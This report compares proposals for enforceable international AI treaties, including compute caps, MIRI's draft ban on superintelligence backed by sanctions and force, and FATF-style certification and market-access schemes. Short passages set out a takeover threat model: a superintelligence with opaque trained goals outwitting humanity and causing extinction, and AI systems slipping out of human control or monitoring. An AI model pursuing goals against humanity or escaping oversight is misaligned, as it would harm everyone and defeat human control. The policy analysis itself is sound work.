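# Enforceable international treaties on AI capacity-building, and the sanctions that could deter states from breaking them

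## What an enforceable treaty on AI capacity would have to contain

In an enforceable treaty on AI capacity, states would accept limits or duties in building artificial intelligence (AI) and agree in advance to penalties for breaking them. As of December 2026, no treaty in force penalises a state for how it develops AI. Many proposals for one exist, and they borrow from older agreements on nuclear material, chemical weapons, the climate and trade. They differ on what states should have to do, and even more on what should happen to states that do not comply.

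"AI capacity-building" has two senses. In United Nations usage it means helping poorer states to gain computing power, skills, data and institutions. The *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) uses it this way, for civilian purposes only. In the wider sense it means anything a state does to enlarge what it can do with AI, including frontier development, which is building systems at or beyond the current limit of capability. A gift of chips to a Zambian university and a new data centre for a leading American laboratory both count in the wider sense.

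Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treat the sharing of AI's benefits and collective security as separate functions, probably for separate institutions. The case for combining them in a single treaty is that the capacity to be shared and the capacity to be limited run on the same hardware, and that states at the frontier and states far behind it each want something from the other. If a treaty only set limits, states with little computing power would be agreeing to stay behind, while a treaty that only offered help would not address the risks at the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists benefit sharing (giving states access to AI resources or gains) among the incentives that might draw in states far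 from the frontier. Benefit sharing also makes a penalty possible, since a state that receives something under a treaty can lose it, but that threat is weak against a state that already leads and receives little.

### How a treaty binds a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to. The declarations that close AI summits, such as the one at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, are non-binding.

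Resolutions of the UN General Assembly also fall short of a treaty. The United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) describes the Assembly's power as making recommendations to member states and the Security Council. All UN members must comply with the Security Council's decisions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council* page, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. Newer UN bodies on AI cannot make binding decisions. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* in Geneva in July 2026, but the Dialogue's purpose is to exchange practices and foster common approaches.

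States usually join a large treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. Where a treaty requires both, signature does not yet amount to consent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing shows that a state is willing to proceed toward ratification and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents when it ratifies, and the interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can often join later, by accession. The treaty enters into force on the terms in its text, typically after a minimum number of ratifications, which can take years. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* record of October 2026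 lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, and the convention was not in force.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that is not a party has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents to them or the same rule has become general custom. A state outside an AI treaty therefore does not breach it by training a giant model. Members cannot force that state to join, because a treaty is void if it was procured by an unlawful threat or use of force. A party may withdraw as the treaty's exit clause allows. If the treaty has no such clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice.

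The Vienna Convention's remedy for breach is poorly suited to an AI treaty. If a state commits a material breach, meaning it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other parties can normally suspend or end the treaty only by unanimous agreement. But if the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, each may suspend the treaty for itself, and a breach of a cap on AI training would probably qualify. Every law-abiding state would then be free to exceed the cap too. Suspension is a reasonable punishment when the treaty grants tariff concessions, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap that no state is supposed to exceed. The convention allows treaties to set their own consequences for breach, and an enforceable AI treaty would have to do so.

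### Principles and rules

A breach of a specific rule, such as "no training run above this size", is easier to prove than a breach of a principle, such as "humans must stay in control of AI". Other states need a measurement, a place and a date to prove that a state broke the rule. Before they can prove that it broke the principle, they must settle what control means, including whether an official who approves a hundred machine decisions a minute is exercising any. The accused government can also endorse the principle while denying that it broke it.

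States sign general principles more readily than specific rules, and principles go out of date more slowly. A rule can also fail to serve its purpose if a developer stays just under the threshold or gets the same capability from a smaller training run. Some proposals try to combine principles and rules through a framework convention, a treaty that sets general principles and leaves detailed duties to later protocols or national law. States did this for ozone, agreeing a general convention in 1985 and adding specific obligations in the Montreal Protocol two years later. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour this form for AI but worry that it could stay too broad, and advise listing the planned protocols at the outset with a timetable for negotiating them.

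### Why most proposals count computation

Drafters most often propose a limit on compute, the computing power that goes into an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each times the running time. If Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, then 10,000 of them running for 29 days perform about 10²⁵ FLOP.

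Scholefield and colleagues collected the compute thresholds in treaty proposals and national rules. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose the lowest, followed by Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set one for reporting. The consequences of crossing a threshold range from a reporting requirement to a prohibition. The last column of the table below applies the arithmetic above.

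| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100 chips needed to reach it in about a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | Biden executive order | 100,000 |

The compute threshold therefore determines what inspectors have to look for. Completing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month takes a site that draws more than 100 megawatts. The hardware for a run of 10²¹ FLOP fits in a cupboard, so a state could police runs of that size only by tracking individual chips.

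Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from Girish Sastry and others. Data centres show up in satellite and infrared images and in electricity demand. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and cloud companies can refuse to rent them out. The other ingredients of AI are much harder to control or measure. A finished model is a file that anyone holding it can copy, the design of an algorithm is hard to measure, and there is no standard measure of the quality of training data.

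Training compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for capability. More compute has tended to bring more capability, but this pattern is not guaranteed to hold. A model's size can mislead too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the compute that developers use after the main training run. And any threshold becomes outdated, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review their threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months.

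Treaty law makes it difficult to change the threshold at that pace. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so amending a number fixed in the main text could leave states under different limits. To avoid this, the drafters would have to let some body change the threshold for all parties, which would be a significant concession for a large state.

### Who holds the computing power

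AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries and companies. *Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates from customs records and domestic chip production figures that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. Production is even more concentrated, with a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricating almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

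A treaty could thus cover more than four-fifths of this hardware if just the United States and China ratified it. Needing only two states for that coverage makes a treaty look simple to negotiate, but it also looks hard to enforce, because these are the two states that others can least easily punish.

The figures are also less certain than the word "countable" implies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips also doubles every nine months, so a state's hardware position could change a great deal during the usual twelve months' notice of withdrawal.

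### The parts of an enforceable design

An enforceable treaty needs five things. The first two are an obligation specific enough that a state can clearly break it, and evidence that lets the other parties learn of a breach. Third, some body must have the authority to decide whether a breach has occurred; otherwise each government will judge its rivals based on its own intelligence and interests. Fourth, a state that breaks the treaty must face a penalty. Finally, the treaty must state what that state can do to return to compliance and end the penalty, because a state that will be penalized whatever it does has no reason to change course.

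Few proposals have all five. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, a compute threshold triggers audits of models, security and management. On-site inspections and monitoring of the chip supply chain provide the evidence. A network of national AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, decides whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. If it does, the state concerned must ensure that development pauses. This consequence falls on the developer, and the list of provisions contains no penalty for a government that lets development continue, and so no procedure for lifting one. Trager and colleagues propose a consequence for states as well. An international organisation certifies states, and certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Regaining the certificate would presumably end the restriction.

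The possible consequences form a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

- Loss of voting rights or aid: the state forfeits its say in the treaty's institutions, or the money, chips and training that came through them.
- Listing: the treaty's body publicly names the state as deficient, so that banks, firms and other states treat it as a higher risk.
- Trade and chip restrictions: other states stop buying its AI products, or stop selling it chips and the machines that make them.
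- Financial sanctions: other states freeze its assets or shut its banks out of their markets.
- Force: other states disable or destroy the data centres in question.

There are four positions on how much of this to build. Supporters of a ban want states to prohibit AI beyond some level, especially artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and to enforce the prohibition with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Supporters of common standards want states to let development continue under shared safety rules and to close their markets to states that do not apply those rules. A third camp wants capacity-building without penalties, as in the General Assembly's resolution and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that China proposed in 2025. A fourth opposes a binding treaty, either on principle or for now. Klein and Patrick took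 the milder view in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, expecting non-binding norms to come first and some of them to become law later.

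## The case for a ban backed by sanctions and force

Treaty law lets a state stay out of any agreement it dislikes, but supporters of a ban on artificial superintelligence think this freedom cannot extend to a technology that could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would cause human extinction. Its goals would come from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model, not from instructions written by engineers. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. If its goals turn out wrong and it can outwit all of humanity, people will not get a chance to try again.

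A government that builds superintelligence imposes this risk on every other population, and other countries can't escape it by choosing not to build their own. Supporters of a ban conclude that every state has the right to stop such a project, much as it may defend itself against an attack, even if the builder never signed a treaty. The ban would also have to hold everywhere. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left the treaty and built them too, and the world has survived all four. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rate a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so in their view even one violation would be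 too many. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

Governments could accept this case without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance is enough, because states already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

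However, the lower figure weakens another part of the case. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, predicts that any government that understood the danger would join willingly, since its own leaders would die too. But it concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A leader who puts the risk at 10% faces similar odds. The less certain governments are of disaster, the more a ban has to rely on threats. The page accepts that military force may be necessary against a state that presses on, even if that means war.

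### A coalition with two states in charge

The parties to MIRI's fifteen-article draft form a coalition under an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the chip registers, coordinates inspections and updates the technical limits. In urgent cases, its Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change ends after thirty days unless the council agrees to keep it.

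An amendment takes effect once the council agrees on it, which makes it easier to update the treaty as fast as AI changes. But other members, such as India or Britain, would be accepting in advance whatever limits the United States and China agree on.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the book's website, shared power more widely through a fifteen-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most decisions needed only a majority. Scher and colleagues now prefer a small council because it can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI. But the change weakens enforcement, because either founding member of the newer council can veto an inspection of its own territory. A majority on the older council could have ordered an inspection of an American site over American objections.

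### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the Technical Body grants an exception |
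| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers had passed the upper limit well before MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

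Parties would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a registered, monitored facility, so that no one could train in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues derived the 16-chip limit from the limits on training. Running at a fast, low-precision setting, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so a developer just under the cluster limit could do small runs undetected. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years.

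Hardware limits alone would not work for long, because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to less than one within three years, and inspectors would have to search people's homes. MIRI therefore proposes to also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them. The Technical Body would class each line of work as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would need a domestic agency to penalise people who carried it out.

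Scher (2025) called a research ban "only a little crazy" in an August talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* One precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Scher conceded that American courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional, and that nobody yet knows how to check that another country is obeying a research ban.

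### Pressure on states outside the coalition

A state that refused to join would lose access to hardware. The Technical Body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of the machines that make AI chips would need the council's consent even between parties, since a state could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Non-parties would also need permission to buy non-AI chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Phones and laptops run on such chips, so a refusal could hurt an economy well beyond its AI sector.

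In a post on how the agreement would treat non-parties, MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from those countries, because their firms could otherwise undercut competitors that pay to comply. Members would gain access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, and MIRI worries that a handful of them moving to a non-party could transform its programme. It proposes paid posts in safer research for former AI developers, and it wants those who continue their work elsewhere to know that they risk arrest.

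None of this would arrive at once. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they offer as one hypothetical path:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and give notice of major training runs.
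3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other states join.
5. Researchers use the pause, possibly for decades, to work out how to build superintelligence safely, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
6. Development resumes under international safeguards.

The penalties belong to the fourth stage. Until then, nothing in the plan punishes a state that goes back on its word.

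### From diplomacy to Article XII

A case would begin when one party questions another. The suspected party must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the case goes to the council, which can order an inspection at short notice. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it may demand closer monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

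Except in emergencies, Article XII requires a state to first try measures such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the state may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chip clusters, or use military force to disable or destroy hardware and facilities. The article's stated justification is self-defence under the UN Charter, extended to cover pre-emptive strikes. International lawyers contest that extension.

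A state may act on "credible evidence" that another state or any other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is working toward superintelligence or is about to start. The draft does not define credible evidence or require the council's prior approval, so the state that wants to strike judges the evidence itself. That state does not have to prove what the developers intended. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so evidence of an illegal training run would be enough. The response must still be necessary and proportionate.

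According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the agreement, members need not enforce the ban against non-members, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against them.

The attacking state does not have to warn the target in advance, but it must issue a public statement when the operation begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the operation's protective purpose, identify the activities and assets being targeted, and commit the state to stopping once specified conditions are met, so that the target knows how to end the attack. The operation must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Article XII also forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change, seizing resources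 or taking territory.

Other parties agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If they kept that promise, an attack on one data centre would be less likely to draw in the target's allies, and the threat of one would be more credible. A party that had broken the training limits would also be bound by the promise not to retaliate. A state that never joined would be free to retaliate, so an attack on it would lack this safeguard against escalation.

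The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state that went too far. Its two members, the United States and China, decide by consensus, so it presumably could not rule against either country without that country's own vote. *Article XII* in the earlier web draft at least required the council to report its review to a conference of all parties, but the later text omits this step.

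A state would gain little protection by leaving the agreement. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it pursued superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for Article XII: the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedent shows a measure can be carried out, not that it will work. All three operations targeted a weaker state without nuclear weapons, so they offer little evidence of what would happen if the United States or China broke the ban.

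### How force entered the proposals

Earlier drafts relied on much milder enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with mandatory safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP upward. Parties would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, settle disputes by negotiation, and negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency later. The draft did not provide for sanctions or the use of force. A party could leave on six months' notice, and the treaty would take effect after two ratifications.

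MIRI's researchers added the penalties two years later. They wrote down the threat of force, which most arms treaties leave implicit, because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement. A government that knows what would provoke an attack is less likely to provoke one by mistake, and a written rule can also limit when others may attack.

Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since moved toward penalties, though not as far. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June essay in the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) wrote that member states could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti also mentions "potential intervention" against data centres without saying what form that would take.

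The two plans also rely on different sources of leverage. Miotti stresses that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply of advanced chips, which gives them leverage over China. MIRI wants China in the coalition from the start, so that the two largest AI powers can press everyone else. Miotti's historical argument is weaker. Miotti writes that sceptics once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But several states have built nuclear weapons since then, and a ban on superintelligence would have to stop states from building it at all.

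### What people could still do with AI

MIRI's draft would leave many uses of AI legal, which addresses a possible objection that such a ban would freeze a useful technology. People could keep using existing AI models, and factories could keep making AI chips, provided that monitors could track the chips and verify their use. Developers could train small models freely and medium-sized ones with approval. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation would remain legal, and the Technical Body could exempt projects in medicine or self-driving cars even from the 10²⁴ limit.

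The objection does hold for future general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. A scientist could keep using today's best model, but could not expect a much better one for years or decades. The size of that loss depends on whether the next few generations of AI would have been safe, and supporters and opponents of the ban already disagree about that.

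The permission to keep using existing models also rests on an assumption. Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much merely by running. They warn that once a system can do this, or could cause a catastrophe in use, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, with more invasive monitoring. According to Miotti's essay, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. An agreement drafted for the models of late 2026 would probably have to restrict their use more.

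### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement," and they repeated the point in the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026. Miotti sees very little interest in Washington in international cooperation. Even so, public figures as far apart as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have called for a prohibition, and more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and asked for binding limits. But MIRI's plan cannot start without both of the governments that would sit on its proposed council, and neither Britain nor Canada is one of them.

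The money at stake makes agreement harder. In the 2025 talk, Scher compared AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. Annual sales and share values measure different things, but the figures suggest that investors in AI would have much more to lose.

The authors believe the agreement would be enough "if implemented today", but they also accept that a new method needing far fewer chips could defeat its limits, perhaps with little warning. Scher warned that monitoring research would become much harder once AI systems do most of it. Inspectors can keep track of a few thousand leading human researchers, but they would then have to know what AI systems are working on in every data centre. Less than a year after Scher's talk, Miotti wrote that the leading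 companies were cutting humans out of AI development.

These two concessions conflict. Because governments are not ready for the full agreement, MIRI outlines a path that starts with confidence-building and leaves penalties for later. But it also warns that delay makes a ban harder to enforce. The longer the early stages last, the further chips spread, the more algorithms improve, and the more time a state that expects inspectors has to hide a data centre.

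## The case for common standards enforced through market access

Under MIRI's plan, no state would face a penalty until the United States and China had negotiated a new treaty and set up its council. Supporters of common standards would start with powers that governments already have. Any government can refuse an import, block an export or tell its banks to be careful with a foreign customer, without a world police force or a long ratification. If enough large markets act together, supporters argue, most states will follow shared safety rules because they would lose trade, finance and technology by breaking them. AI development would continue under those rules, so governments would not first have to agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

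One of the main examples is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, yet by its own count 206 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

### How FATF puts pressure on a state

The standards consist of 40 Recommendations. A country should, for example, criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and require its banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Officials from other countries then evaluate the country. According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, they compare its statutes and regulations with the 40 Recommendations and separately rate its results on 11 "immediate outcomes", because a country can have an excellent law and never prosecute anyone under it.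 The country may comment on drafts and meet the evaluators, but FATF's plenary, the meeting of its members, has the final say on the report. A full round of evaluations now takes six years, down from an average of ten.

A bad report can put a country on a public list. Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025) gives four triggers, any one of which is enough:

- The country falls well short on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
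- It falls well short on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
- Its effectiveness is low on at least six outcomes.

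The country normally gets a year to fix the problems before FATF names it. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with it and asks its political leaders for a commitment, as FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes. FATF then puts the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which it updates every February, June and October.

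Monaco shows how a country gets off the list. It committed to an action plan in June 2024. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), the plan required it, among other things, to strengthen its financial intelligence unit, apply tougher penalties and ask other countries more often to seize criminal assets. FATF found the plan substantially complete in June 2026. Experts must then visit a country to check that its reforms will last, according to a chart from FATF (2025). FATF took Monaco off the list in October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

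The "black list" is for the most serious cases and contains three countries. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar, and to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For North Korea, these include closing its banks' foreign branches and ending correspondent relationships, in which a foreign bank holds an account for a local bank and passes on its payments.

Grey-listing carries almost no formal penalty. FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries and opposes cutting off whole classes of customers. Most of the punishment comes from private banks, and governments give them reasons to impose it. In October 2026 the American regulator FinCEN told banks to consider FATF's stance in their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The European Union and Britain also use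 both lists to compile their own registers of high-risk countries. A bank that keeps its customers in a listed country may face more checks and more legal risk, which can cost more than a small account earns. Some banks leave, which bankers call "de-risking". A 2021 IMF paper, cited by the Basel Institute on Governance, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing.

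This arrangement avoids a common weakness of sanctions. No government has to find the political will to punish a particular country, because thousands of banks make the decision for commercial reasons. But nobody can set the size of the penalty or end it on the day the country complies.

Most countries complete their plans. By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions and had since removed 85 of them, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. But Cambodia, Nicaragua, Panama and Pakistan have each been on the grey list more than once. Ratings for effectiveness are also, on average, less than half as strong as ratings for law, which suggests that governments have found it easier to pass laws against money laundering than to enforce them.

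### Wagman's proposal to copy FATF

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, published in Fortune in May, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes a similar system for AI. Wagman chaired FATF's risk group and headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Wagman argues that a company that slows down while its rivals continue loses ground without making anyone safer, and that a government that restrains its own companies has the same problem with other governments. Wagman thinks nuclear arms control is a poor guide to solving this, because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests. Private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world, much as banks run the financial system.

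Governments would first agree on high-level norms for risks that already worry nearly all of them. They would turn these norms into criteria for real-world outcomes, since rules about technical processes could be obsolete within months. Independent panels of government and industry members would judge companies and states against the criteria. Those that passed would gain trust, market access and cooperation, and those that failed would face increasingly severe consequences. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but insufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to apply the pressure.

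The essay does not settle who would appoint the panels, what the first and last steps of the escalation would be, or how to stop industry members from judging their own companies too leniently. Outcome criteria are also harder to apply to AI than to money laundering. FATF's evaluators can count prosecutions and seized assets, but a panel assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened would have no outcomes to count, and would have to judge a state by its test results and near misses.

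### Certificates for states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more detailed design. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify states, leaving each state to regulate its own companies. To earn a certificate, a state might have to license every frontier model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, every company that trains such models, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects.

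Member states would use their own laws to ban imports of AI products from uncertified states. The ban would also cover goods designed with those products. A carmaker in a certified state, for example, could not sell a car to members if it had designed the brakes with a model trained in an uncertified state. Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified states, which would then lose both customers for their AI industries and the supplies to build them.

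In a stronger version, a state could keep its own certificate only if it had written these trade bans into law. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave the job to others. With the ban already in law, a government would instead have to spend effort to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version would be harder to launch and could unravel if an important market left. If the European Union withdrew, for example, the remaining members would have less reason to keep out uncertified products.

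Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits how states oversee their airlines, and each government decides which airlines to let in. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of those standards. Opening the skies to foreign airlines has not led to deadly competition to cut safety. Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself declined.

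Such bodies can be set up quickly. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created the aviation agency. Trager and colleagues want states to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit, but they concede that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation. Because governments might use the organisation to learn the secrets of rival laboratories, national regulators would inspect the companies and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. The IAIO would then depend on the American and Chinese governments for much of its information about the most advanced models.

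The board's membership matters for the same reason. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, alongside other states, technical experts and civil society. The leading states might stay out without reserved seats, but having them would let those states help oversee the body that decides on their own certificates.

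The IAIO would also cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and they expect military arms control to take longer. But a government could escape the standards by moving a dangerous project from a company to its defence ministry.

### Institutes with the power to pause a model

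The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would close this gap by covering military as well as civilian models. It is conditional because a developer may exceed the compute threshold as long as the resulting model passes its audits. National AI Safety Institutes would set and update the threshold and evaluate models during training, with access to the models' inner workings. To avoid a pause, a developer would have to convince the institute that its model poses no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

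Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each uses. The rules would apply even to an international research laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty can be effective only if both the United States and China take part.

Its weakest point is the evidence an institute would use to decide. Evaluation results can change with the wording of a prompt, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's own institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute that demanded strong proof of safety might have to pause nearly every model above the threshold, while one that accepted weaker proof could let a dangerous model through. Each institute would also be part of the government whose companies it was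 judging. Institutes might have to accept one another's results, because security rules could prevent a foreign institute from examining a model closely.

The schemes place the decision, and the cost of failing, in different hands:

| Scheme | Who decides | What a deficient state loses |
|---|---|---|
| FATF | Plenary of members, after evaluation by peers | Banks' confidence; on the black list, banking links |
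| Wagman's proposal | Panels of public and private experts | Market access and cooperation, in rising steps |
| IAIO | The organisation's certifiers, under its board | AI sales to members; chips and models from them |
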